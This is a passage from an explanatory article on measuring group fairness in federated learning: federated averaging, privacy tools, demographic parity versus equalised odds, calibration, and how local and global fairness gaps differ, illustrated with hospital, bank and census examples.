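# Fairness metrics for models trained across several parties

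## How parties train a model together, and what a fairness metric needs to see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several owners keep to themselves. Each owner is a *party* (much of the literature says "client"), which can be as large as a hospital or a bank or as small as one phone. A fairness metric is a number that compares how a model treats different people, most often two demographic groups such as women and men. Computing it takes a few lines of code when all the records are in one table, but in federated learning no such table exists, and sometimes nobody involved knows which people are women and which are men.

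Suppose three eye hospitals want a model that detects glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, from images of the retina. They may not share patient records with each other, so they train the model jointly while each keeps its own images. A regulator then asks whether the model works equally well for women and men. Each hospital can check only its own patients, and the company that coordinates the training has no patient data.

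### One round of federated averaging

The standard training method is federated averaging, which *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced for mobile phones. A central server runs the training in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a round into five steps, which the hospitals would go through as follows.

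1. The server selects the parties for this round. With three hospitals it takes all of them; with millions of phones it takes a random sample.
2. The server sends each selected party the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the weights, $w_t$).
3. Each hospital trains that model on its own patients. It takes a small batch $b$ of images, measures the model's error $\ell$ on them, and moves the weights a short step in the direction that reduces the error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ sets the length of the step. After one or more passes through its data, hospital $k$ has its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$.
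4. Each hospital sends its version to the server, along with the number of patients it trained on, $n_k$.
5. The server averages the versions, in proportion to those numbers, to get the next shared model:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k .$$

If the hospitals have 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 patients and return values of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 for one weight, its new value is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.04, and the next round begins.

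If every hospital took just one step, using all its patients at once, the average of their models would exactly equal the result of one step on the pooled data. This is no longer true with many local steps, and an average of two neural networks can be worse than either. McMahan and colleagues tested averaging on pairs of digit-recognition models, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was bad when the two models started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either model alone. Step 2 gives every party the same starting weights.

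At the end of a round, the server has model weights and three patient counts. It does not receive patients' sex, so the regulator cannot assess fairness between the sexes from this information alone. Weighting by patient count also gives the largest hospital the most influence over the model. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* that the average can under-represent protected groups if that hospital's patients do not resemble the wider population.

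### How the data divides among the parties

The three hospitals record the same things about different patients, which is called a horizontal split. In a vertical split, the parties record different things about the same people. The terms come from *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019). Its example of a horizontal split is two regional banks with similar businesses but few customers in common. Its example of a vertical split is a bank and an online shop in the same city, which serve largely the same residents, but the bank has their credit records and the shop has their browsing histories. After training on a vertical split, each party holds only the part of the model that deals with its own features, so the parties must cooperate for every prediction. An auditor therefore cannot run the model on one party's records alone.

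The number of parties matters as well. Avent and colleagues put a typical federation of institutions at 2 to 100 parties, nearly always online, each with an identifier the server can use to contact it. A federation of phones can have up to ten billion. A round might use 50 to 5,000 of them, 5% or more of which drop out before it ends, and a given phone will probably take part only once. Data on phones is always split horizontally. Phones may also join only when they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, which affects measurement as much as training. A gap measured at three in the morning covers only people whose phones are charging then, and Avent and colleagues warn that the hour can correlate with day-shift and night-shift work.

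### The three items behind every group metric

To compare groups, a metric needs up to three items about each person: the model's prediction, the true label (whether the patient really has glaucoma) and the sensitive attribute that defines the groups (here, sex). Metrics that compare error rates need all three. Demographic parity doesn't need the true label, because it compares only how often each group gets a positive prediction.

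The hospitals are in the easiest position if they record sex. In *FairFedMed*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset close to this case from 16,681 patients of Massachusetts Eye and Ear, with gender, race, age and three other attributes recorded. Even in this dataset, the true label required a separate visual field test within 30 days of the image. A hospital that has the images but has not run the test can produce predictions but cannot calculate error rates.

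On a phone, the label often comes from ordinary use, since the next word someone types shows whether the keyboard predicted it correctly. The sensitive attribute is usually missing. Avent and colleagues add that people and devices often don't match one to one, particularly outside Western countries, so a phone may have several users even if its owner has stated their sex.

A vertical split can divide labels, sensitive attributes and other features among the parties in almost any way. *Achieving Model Fairness in Vertical Federated Learning* (2021) assumes one "active" party with both the labels and the sensitive attributes, "passive" parties with neither, and a trustworthy server that may see both. *FairVFL* (2022) puts the labels on one platform, each sensitive attribute on its own platform, and the other features on different platforms, so no party has all three items for even one person.

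| Setting | Prediction | True label | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, horizontal split | Each hospital | Each hospital, after a test | Each hospital, if it records it |
| Phones, horizontal split | Each phone | Each phone, from use | Often nobody |
| Vertical split with an active party | Parties jointly | Active party | Active party |
| Vertical split over many platforms | Parties jointly | Task platform | A separate platform per attribute |

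The server has none of this in the horizontal cases. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) lists the server's lack of protected attributes and demographic breakdowns among the basic reasons fairness is harder to measure here than on pooled data.

### Tools for combining numbers without showing them

Answering the regulator's question requires only totals across the three hospitals: how many women have glaucoma, how many of those women the model caught, and the same two numbers for men. A hospital may still be unwilling to share its own counts, and even a total can reveal something about a patient. Three techniques address different parts of this problem.

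*Secure aggregation* lets a server obtain a sum without seeing the individual numbers. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) does this with random masks that cancel when the numbers are added. Suppose the model correctly flagged 40, 25 and 15 women at hospitals A, B and C, and all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, as a clock does at 12. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds and the other subtracts: 300 for A and B, 450 for A and C, and 120 for B and C. Hospital A sends 40 + 300 + 450 = 790, B sends 25 − 300 + 120, which wraps to 845, and C sends 15 − 450 − 120, which wraps to 445. Each message looks random, but their sum is 2,080, which wraps to 80, the true total. The total is still visible, so if there were only two hospitals, either could subtract its own count to find the other's.

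*Secret sharing* splits a value into random-looking pieces. Hospital A could split its 40 into 512, 871 and 657, which add up to 2,040, or 40 modulo 1,000. Any two of the pieces reveal nothing about the value. More flexible schemes produce $n$ pieces, any $t$ of which recover the value, while fewer than $t$ reveal nothing. Bonawitz and colleagues use such a scheme because a phone that drops out partway leaves its partners' masks uncancelled, which turns the sum into noise. The phones therefore exchange shares of the masks in advance, so that those remaining can give the server enough shares to remove the uncancelled masks. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of its users.

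*Differential privacy* limits what the result itself reveals about anyone. It requires the computation to include randomness, usually added noise. A randomised computation $\mathcal{A}$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

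The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much one person's data can affect the result. With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding or removing a patient makes any result at most about 11% more likely; with $\varepsilon = 1$, at most about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller budget therefore means stronger privacy and more noise. The term $\delta$ lets the probability exceed that limit by a small amount. Systems differ in what they count as "one person", so the definition needs checking. Avent and colleagues let $D$ and $D'$ differ in all the records of one party. This protects the owner when each party is a phone, but among hospitals it would hide an entire hospital, which takes far more noise than hiding one patient.

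Forms of differential privacy differ in who adds the noise. In *central* differential privacy, a trusted server sees the true numbers and adds noise before releasing anything. In *local* differential privacy, each party adds noise before sending anything, so nobody needs to trust the server, but the results are less accurate. If 10,000 people each add independent noise to a yes-or-no answer, the standard deviation of the error in the total is 100 times that of a single draw, whereas a trusted server needs only one draw. The local deployments that Avent and colleagues cite, at Google, Apple, Microsoft and Snap, therefore rely on very large numbers of users. In an intermediate approach, each party adds a little noise and secure aggregation lets the server see only the total, which contains enough noise to protect privacy.

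### Fairness to parties and fairness to people

*Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "algorithmic" fairness, which concerns groups such as women or ethnic minorities, from "client" fairness, which concerns the parties. A search for "fairness in federated learning" will mostly find work on client fairness. In the 121 papers that Taik and colleagues reviewed, the dominant definition of fairness in performance is a form of client fairness: the fairer of two models is the one whose accuracy (or another measure of performance) varies less from party to party.

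A model can do perfectly on that definition and badly by women. Take two hospitals with 1,000 patients each.

| | Men: correct / total | Women: correct / total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 760 / 800 | 140 / 200 | 90% |
| Hospital B | 760 / 800 | 140 / 200 | 90% |
| Both | 1,520 / 1,600 (95%) | 280 / 400 (70%) | 90% |

The model is equally accurate at both hospitals, but it is wrong about 5% of the men and 30% of the women. Conversely, if it were right about 95% of both sexes at A and 75% of both at B, its accuracy would be 85% for both women and men but would differ by 20 percentage points between the hospitals.

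Equal performance across parties has some merit as a fairness goal when each party is one person. A model that worked equally well on every phone would also work equally well for every group of phone owners, and nobody would need to know who belongs to which group. Avent and colleagues suggest roughly this goal, "equal access to effective models", for cases where sensitive attributes are unavailable. The argument does not apply to hospitals, because a model's accuracy at a hospital is an average over its patients, which can hide a difference in accuracy between women and men.

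Other researchers call a system fair when each party benefits in proportion to what it contributes. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) calls this desert-based fairness, meaning that a party that supplies better data or takes part in more rounds should get a better model. Researchers often estimate each party's contribution with the Shapley value, which averages how much the party improves the result over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. Taik and colleagues object that this kind of fairness mainly protects the system from free riders. A clinic whose patients differ from the majority can look like a low contributor and get a worse model, which harms its patients.

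Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, measured how much each party contributed to the model's demographic parity, tolerance of noisy data and resistance to adversarial examples. No party contributed the most to all of them, and the dimensions were largely independent. A scheme that rewards parties only for improving accuracy therefore can't be relied on to reward those that make the model fairer between groups.

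Only a minority of research on fairness in federated learning deals with demographic groups. Salazar and colleagues found 216 research articles with "federated" and a word such as "fair", "bias" or "equal" in the title. Only 48 of them, about 22%, dealt specifically with group fairness, and these dated from 2020 to March 2025. The share is approximate because a title search misses papers that use other terms for the subject. The emphasis has not obviously shifted since, and *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) lists group fairness as just one of seven notions of fairness. That survey is organised around how well the model performs for the parties and what they can contribute.

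The experiments also differ from the hospital setting in the opening example. Taik and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the papers in their review tested their methods on data from the intended field. Work on group fairness typically takes a standard dataset, such as Adult (census records) or COMPAS (criminal risk scores), and splits it into artificial parties. *FairFedMed* is closer to practice, though its glaucoma patients all come from one hospital and Li and colleagues divided them into three sites themselves. Its chest X-rays come from two separate collections, but they sampled the images so that 40.5% at each site show disease, which removes a difference between hospitals that a real audit would have to handle.

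## What demographic parity and equalised odds require, and when they conflict

A regulator who asks whether a glaucoma model works equally well for women and men could mean at least two things. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each sex, while equalised odds requires it to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for each sex. Unless glaucoma is equally common in women and men, no useful model can meet both requirements.

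### The definitions

Let $Y = 1$ if a patient has glaucoma and $\hat{Y} = 1$ if the model flags the patient. Let $A$ be the sensitive attribute, here 0 for women and 1 for men. Demographic parity requires

$$\Pr[\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0] = \Pr[\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1].$$

Each side is a group's *selection rate*, the share of the group that gets a positive prediction. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this equality statistical parity and point out that when it holds, a person's prediction gives no clue to which group they belong to.

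Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two criteria that also use the true label $Y$. *Equal opportunity* requires equal true positive rates:

$$\Pr[\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = 1, A = 0] = \Pr[\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = 1, A = 1].$$

The model must catch the same share of women with glaucoma as of men with glaucoma. *Equalised odds* also requires equal false positive rates, so the same equation must hold with $Y = 0$. This means the model must wrongly flag the same share of women without glaucoma as of men without it.

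Demographic parity is also called "independence" or "equal acceptance rate", and equalised odds is also called "separation" or "error rate balance" (Alves, Bernier and colleagues, *Survey on Fairness Notions and Related Tensions*).

### Gaps, ratios and reporting choices

Real models rarely meet these equations exactly, so auditors report how far off they are. With $s$ for the selection rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, the usual gaps are:

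- demographic parity gap: $|s_0 - s_1|$
- equal opportunity gap: $|\text{TPR}_0 - \text{TPR}_1|$
- equalised odds gap: $\max\left(|\text{TPR}_0 - \text{TPR}_1|,\ |\text{FPR}_0 - \text{FPR}_1|\right)$

The alternative is to divide one group's rate by the other's. This form comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment law, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). A ratio can show a large disparity where the gap is small. Selection rates of 2% and 1% have a gap of only 0.01 but a ratio of 0.5. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a bank approves 95% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of approval rates is 0.95, well above the 80% threshold, but the bank rejects women twice as often as men. The gap is 0.05 either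 way. According to *Group Fairness Metrics*, satisfying demographic parity does not directly imply compliance with discrimination law.

The two differences in equalised odds can be combined in several ways. Suppose the model catches 70% of women with glaucoma and 80% of men, and wrongly flags 16% of healthy women and 10% of healthy men. Subtracting the men's rates from the women's gives −0.10 and +0.06. Ignoring signs, the larger difference is 0.10 and the average is 0.08. With signs kept, the average is −0.02. IBM's *Average odds difference metric* keeps the signs, so that a negative value indicates bias against the monitored group. But the two differences can then cancel, as they nearly do here, even though the model is worse for women on both rates. In a GitHub discussion, a contributor to Fairlearn, an open-source library of fairness metrics, was surprised that IBM's toolkit would allow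 this. Fairlearn reports the larger difference by default and offers the average size as an option.

With more than two groups, Fairlearn subtracts the smallest rate from the largest. Selection rates of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.50 give a demographic parity gap of 0.20. Adding a group can widen this gap but cannot narrow it, so gaps are not comparable between hospitals whose ethnic categories differ.

A model may also choose among more than two outcomes, such as discharge, a follow-up visit or surgery. For this case Dwork and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences over all outcomes:

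$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_k \left| \Pr[\hat{Y} = k \mid A = 0] - \Pr[\hat{Y} = k \mid A = 1] \right|.$$

If the model assigns the three outcomes to 50%, 30% and 20% of women and to 40%, 30% and 30% of men, the distance is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1. For equalised odds, the auditor makes the same comparison within each true class.

If the prediction is a number, such as a risk score, demographic parity requires that, for every threshold, the same share of each group scores above it. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* also suggests comparing the groups' average predictions. This is simpler but can miss large differences between groups. For example, if every woman scores 0.5 while half the men score 0 and half score 1, the averages match.

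### Why different base rates force a choice

The people whom a model flags are those it flags correctly and those it flags by mistake. For a group with base rate $p$, the selection rate is therefore

$$s = p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - p) \cdot \text{FPR}.$$

Now suppose that equalised odds holds, so both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

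$$s_1 - s_0 = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times (p_1 - p_0).$$

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) derives the conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds. For example, suppose 600 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women have glaucoma, and a model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for both groups. The model satisfies equalised odds, but it flags 520 men and 310 women, so it violates demographic parity.

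| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Have glaucoma | 600 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (80%) | 480 | 240 |
| Do not have glaucoma | 400 | 700 |
| Wrongly flagged (10%) | 40 | 70 |
| All flagged | 520 (52%) | 310 (31%) |

Equalised odds holds exactly, but the demographic parity gap is 0.52 − 0.31 = 0.21, which is (0.8 − 0.1) × (0.6 − 0.3).

Both criteria can hold only if this product is zero, which requires either equal base rates or equal true and false positive rates. In the second case, the model flags people with and without the disease equally often, so it is useless. Bargh and colleagues illustrate this case with an imaginary bank, where 10% of younger mortgage applicants and a third of more experienced workers would repay on time. A model that approves 30% of the good risks and 30% of the bad ones in each group satisfies both criteria, but it does no better than approving 30% of applicants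 at random.

Because the factor TPR − FPR in the formula cannot exceed 1, a model that satisfies equalised odds has a demographic parity gap no larger than the difference in base rates. With base rates of 0.30 and 0.32, the gap is at most 0.02, which few auditors would object to. The gap grows as the model improves, and a perfect model for the patients in the table would have a gap of 0.30.

Demographic parity and equal opportunity can both hold, as Alves and colleagues note, because equal opportunity allows false positive rates to differ between groups. The hospitals could flag 52% of women while still catching 80% of those with glaucoma, but only by raising the women's false positive rate from 10% to 40%, which would increase false alarms among healthy women from 70 to 280.

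### Calibration and the COMPAS dispute

Many models give a risk score $S$ instead of a yes or no. A score is *calibrated* between groups if it means the same for each of them:

$$\Pr[Y = 1 \mid S = s, A = 0] = \Pr[Y = 1 \mid S = s, A = 1] \quad \text{for every } s.$$

A stricter version also requires this probability to equal $s$, so that among people with a score of 0.7, 70% of the women and 70% of the men have the disease. If the figure were 50% for both sexes, the score would meet only the looser definition.

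Calibration became prominent through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, answered that the label was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend. This property is called *predictive parity*, and it is similar to calibration but applies to yes-or-no labels.

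Both sides could be right, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with one equation. Let PPV be the share of positive predictions that are correct, and FNR the false negative rate, which is 1 − TPR. Then for each group

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1 - p} \cdot \frac{1 - \text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1 - \text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only a difference in their base rates $p$ can make their false positive rates differ, and it always does unless there are no false positives. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal PPV and FNR, these base rates make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Chouldechova calculated that matching the false positive rates while keeping PPV equal would mean missing around 70% of the Black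 defendants who reoffend. Allowing even a small difference in PPV makes the errors much easier to balance.

The glaucoma model has the reverse problem. It satisfies equalised odds, so its flags cannot be equally reliable for men and women. Of the men it flags, 92% have glaucoma (480 of 520), but only 77% of the women do (240 of 310). A doctor who knows this has a reason to treat a flag differently depending on the patient's sex.

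Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. Their three conditions are calibration in the strict sense, the same average score for the positive members of both groups, and the same average score for the negative members of both groups. All three can hold exactly only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. They can hold approximately only if the data come close to one of those cases. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to scores that people assign.

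Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration, each applied to the whole range of scores. They also prove that passing a finite list of such tests never certifies a model as fair, because the model fails some other test as long as the groups' data differ.

### The case for each criterion

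The best argument for demographic parity is that it still works when true labels are missing. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) argues that it also works when labels come from flawed or biased measurement. For example, a company's past hiring records show whom its managers preferred, and those preferences may be the problem under investigation. Chouldechova adds that employers and universities may want, or be legally required, to hire or admit groups in equal proportion. Bargh and colleagues report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks for an equivalent check when an organisation uses profiling to select people for closer investigation. Often nobody knows the true labels of the people who were not selected.

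The main objection to demographic parity is that a model can meet it while treating one group badly. Hardt and colleagues describe a lender that accepts the same share of applicants from two groups, but chooses qualified applicants from one and unqualified applicants from the other. This can happen unintentionally when the training data include too few people from the second group for the model to tell who in it is qualified. Dwork and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which a firm interviews enough minority candidates to pass an audit but does not look for the best ones. They also note that parity for a whole group does not guarantee parity for its subgroups. A simpler objection applies in medicine. If a disease really is more common in men, equal selection rates mean missing sick men or alarming healthy women.

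Equalised odds avoids that problem because a perfect model always satisfies it. Hardt and colleagues also argue that it shifts the burden of poor predictions from the people misjudged to the organisation making them, which can collect better data. They estimated the effect on a lender's profit from 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute. A lender using one threshold for everyone would keep 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black applicants who would not default would find it much harder than others to get a loan. The lender would keep 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Equalised odds reduces profit more than equal opportunity because the lender has to be as inaccurate about every group as it is about the one it predicts worst.

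All of this depends on the label being right, and Hardt and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable or biased. In COMPAS, for example, the label records whether the police caught someone reoffending, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If they catch offenders from one group more often, the measured error rates will be wrong by different amounts for each group. Adjusting the data does not necessarily help. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual metrics then suggested parity, but data from an audit study showed a remaining disparity of about 10%.

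All of these criteria use only the score, the label and the group, so none can distinguish two cases in which the statistics for those three items are identical. Hardt and colleagues constructed two imaginary cases like this. In one, the best score uses group membership, or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses only wealth, which directly affects whether people repay. Most people would judge these cases differently. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend treating a gap as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination.

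### When the parties have different base rates and labels

A federation of hospitals may not have one answer to the question of which criteria are compatible. Suppose the glaucoma model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for both sexes at every hospital. At hospital A, 30% of both women and men have glaucoma, so the model flags 31% of each and meets both criteria. Hospital B has the patients in the table, and its demographic parity gap is 0.21. If hospital C has the opposite pattern, with glaucoma in 60% of women and 30% of men, its gap is also 0.21 but favours the other sex. A rule that flags more women everywhere would help at B and make things worse at C. (Whether to judge each hospital separately or all patients together is a further choice.)

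The parties may also disagree about which errors matter. *GLOCALFAIR* (Meerza, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets each party decide whether to emphasise true or false positive rates in its own training. The paper's example is brain tumour detection, where missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm. A bank would probably weigh the two errors differently.

Bargh and colleagues recommend checking the base rates before relying on demographic parity. This is easy on pooled data, but in federated learning the parties must first agree to share or securely combine their counts of positive labels in each group.

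The parties may define their labels differently. In the credit data that Hardt and colleagues used, a score of 620 corresponds to an 18% chance of defaulting on at least one account, but only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. Two banks that used these two definitions would report very different base rates for identical customers.

Incomplete testing causes a similar problem. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 women at a hospital have glaucoma, but the hospital tests too few women and records only 150 cases. As before, the model flags 240 of the women with glaucoma and 70 of those without it. If the unrecorded cases are as easy to detect as the recorded ones, the model appears to catch 120 of 150 cases, which is still 80%. But the hospital counts the other 120 correct flags as mistakes, so the false positive rate appears to be 190 out of 850, or 22%, instead of 10%. If the hospital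 tests all its men, it will report an equalised odds gap of 0.12 for a model that has none. The missing diagnoses don't affect the women's selection rate, which is still 31%.

Differences in disease rates between women and men are a reason to prefer equalised odds, while differences in labelling are a reason to prefer demographic parity. The hospitals cannot tell from the counts alone which difference they have, since a recorded rate of 15% could mean less glaucoma or less testing. To find out, each hospital would have to test a random sample of its patients in the same way.

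## Measuring the gap inside each party or over all parties together

Once the hospitals have agreed on a criterion, they must decide whose patients to compare. A *local gap* is the difference between the women and men at one hospital, while the *global gap* is the difference between all the women and all the men in the network. A model can have a large global gap with no local gap at any hospital, or a large local gap at every hospital with no global gap.

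### How local rates combine into global ones

Let $K$ be the party that holds a person's record. The local demographic parity gap at party $k$ is

$$\left| \Pr[\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0, K = k] - \Pr[\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1, K = k] \right|,$$

and dropping the condition $K = k$ gives the global gap. Equalised odds works the same way: Zhou and Goel, in *Fairness Is Not Universal*, calculate the usual gap from the error rates of one party's people.

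*The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures fairness in models that choose among several diagnoses by comparing how often they recognise each diagnosis in women and in men. This is equivalent to equalised odds when there are only two outcomes, but it is a weaker test when there are more, because it ignores which wrong diagnosis people get.

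A group's global selection rate is a weighted average of its rates at the parties. If $s_{a,k}$ is the selection rate of group $a$ at party $k$, and $q_{a,k}$ is the share of all members of group $a$ who are at party $k$, then $s_a = \sum_k q_{a,k}\, s_{a,k}$. Women's rates get women's weights and men's rates get men's weights, so the difference between the groups has two parts:

$$s_1 - s_0 = \underbrace{\sum_k q_{1,k}\,(s_{1,k} - s_{0,k})}_{\text{local differences}} + \underbrace{\sum_k (q_{1,k} - q_{0,k})\, s_{0,k}}_{\text{uneven distribution}} .$$

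The local differences keep their signs, so they can cancel. The uneven-distribution term can be large even if no party treats the sexes differently, because women and men may be unevenly spread across parties with different selection rates.

### No gap in either department, but a large one overall

*Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a college whose two departments each count as a party.

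| Department | Women applying | Women admitted | Men applying | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 18 (20%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| B | 10 | 8 (80%) | 90 | 72 (80%) |
| Both | 100 | 26 (26%) | 100 | 74 (74%) |

Each department admits women and men at the same rate, so both local gaps are zero. The college overall admits 26% of women and 74% of men, a global gap of 0.48. The whole gap arises because women and men apply to the two departments in different proportions: (0.1 − 0.9) × 0.2 + (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.48. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

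Wang and colleagues prove that the global gap can be arbitrarily close to 1 while every local gap is zero. The global gap can also be zero when every local gap is large. No fixed weighted average of the local gaps therefore yields the global gap, and a regulator who receives only each hospital's local gap cannot work out the gap for the network. The hospitals would have to supply counts for each group, or securely add them up.

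### Opposite local gaps that cancel

Hamman and Dutta give the reverse case in *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2023). Two banks have the same number of customers, and half of each bank's customers are women and half are men. The model approves every man and no woman at one bank, and every woman and no man at the other. The local gap at each bank is 1, the largest possible, but the global gap is 0 because the model approves half of the women and half of the men across the two banks.

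The glaucoma model shows a milder version of this effect at hospitals B and C, which each have a demographic parity gap of 0.21, but in opposite directions. If each hospital has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the two together flag 520 + 310 = 830 patients of each sex, so the global gap is zero.

Equalised odds holds both locally and globally in that example, but only because the error rates are the same at both hospitals. Suppose an old clinic and a new clinic use different cameras, and the model detects 60% of glaucoma cases on the old clinic's images and 90% on the new clinic's, for both sexes. The old clinic has 90 women and 10 men with glaucoma, and the new clinic has 10 women and 90 men. The model then detects 54 + 9 = 63 of the 100 cases in women and 6 + 81 = 87 of the 100 cases in men. Neither clinic has an equal opportunity gap, but the global gap is 0.24.

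The weights here are each clinic's share of the women *with glaucoma* and its share of the men *with glaucoma*. Both clinics could have equal numbers of female and male patients and still produce this gap if the disease is unevenly distributed. For false positive rates, the weights come from the patients without the disease. Local gaps can also cancel out. Suppose each clinic has half of the sick women and half of the sick men. If one clinic's model detects 90% of sick women and 60% of sick men, and the other's detects 60% of sick women and 90% of sick men, each clinic has a local gap of 0.30 but there is no global gap.

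### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

Hamman and Dutta separate these effects using *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the sensitive attribute and the prediction it is

$$I(A; \hat{Y}) = \sum_{a, \hat{y}} \Pr[a, \hat{y}] \, \log_2 \frac{\Pr[a, \hat{y}]}{\Pr[a]\,\Pr[\hat{y}]} .$$

This is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. If half the people are women, its maximum is 1 bit, which means that the prediction reveals a person's sex completely. Hamman and Dutta call it the global disparity. Their local disparity is the same quantity calculated inside each party and then averaged by party size:

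$$I(A; \hat{Y} \mid K) = \sum_k \Pr[K = k] \; I(A; \hat{Y} \mid K = k) .$$

It is zero only if every party satisfies demographic parity. For equalised odds, the calculation also conditions on the true label.

Both disparities then split into parts, none of which can be negative:

$$I(A; \hat{Y}) = \text{unique} + \text{redundant}, \qquad I(A; \hat{Y} \mid K) = \text{unique} + \text{masked}.$$

*Unique* disparity is the information about a person's sex that the prediction provides but the person's party does not. *Redundant* disparity is the information that both provide. *Masked* disparity is the information available only from the two together. To calculate the unique part, Hamman and Dutta consider every joint distribution of sex, prediction and party that preserves the observed relationships between sex and prediction and between sex and party. The unique part is the smallest local disparity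 among these distributions, and subtraction gives the other two parts.

Three loan examples, each with two banks of equal size, show the parts in pure form.

| Customers | Model's decisions | Local disparity | Global disparity | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half women at each bank | Approves all men and no women | 1 bit | 1 bit | Unique |
| 90% women at bank 1, 90% men at bank 2 | Approves everyone at bank 2 and nobody at bank 1 | 0 | 0.53 bits | Redundant |
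| Half women at each bank | Approves men at bank 1 and women at bank 2 | 1 bit | 0 | Masked |

The figure of 0.53 bits is how much the decision reduces uncertainty about a customer's sex. Before seeing the decision, a guess is right half the time, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards a guess is right 90% of the time, which leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits. The admissions table also shows pure redundant disparity, of about 0.17 bits.

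The theorems follow from the two sums. Eliminating every local disparity also eliminates the global one exactly when there is no redundant disparity, which is always the case if every party has the same proportion of women. If there is any masked disparity, some party remains unfair even when the model is globally fair. Equal proportions of women do not rule this out, as the third loan example shows, so an auditor who finds no global gap still has to check each party. If the proportions are equal and no party has a gap, the auditor does not need to check for a global one.

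Another of Hamman and Dutta's theorems, that local disparity is always below global disparity if and only if the masked part is zero, is too strong as stated. Subtracting the sum for local disparity from the sum for global disparity leaves the redundant part minus the masked part, so local disparity is lower whenever the masked part is smaller than the redundant part, even if the masked part is not zero. In one of their own runs, local disparity is 0.0262 bits and global disparity is 0.0342 bits, with a masked part of 0.0262 bits.

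### The three parts in census data

Hamman and Dutta trained a small neural network by federated averaging on Adult, the 1994 US census data, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They divided the data between two parties in three ways. The first split was random. The second put most of the women at one party and most of the men at the other. The third put mainly high-earning men and low-earning women at one party and the remaining people at the other. They then repeated the training with a penalty that pushed each party towards demographic parity on its own data.

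| Division of the data | Local penalty | Local | Global | Unique | Redundant | Masked |
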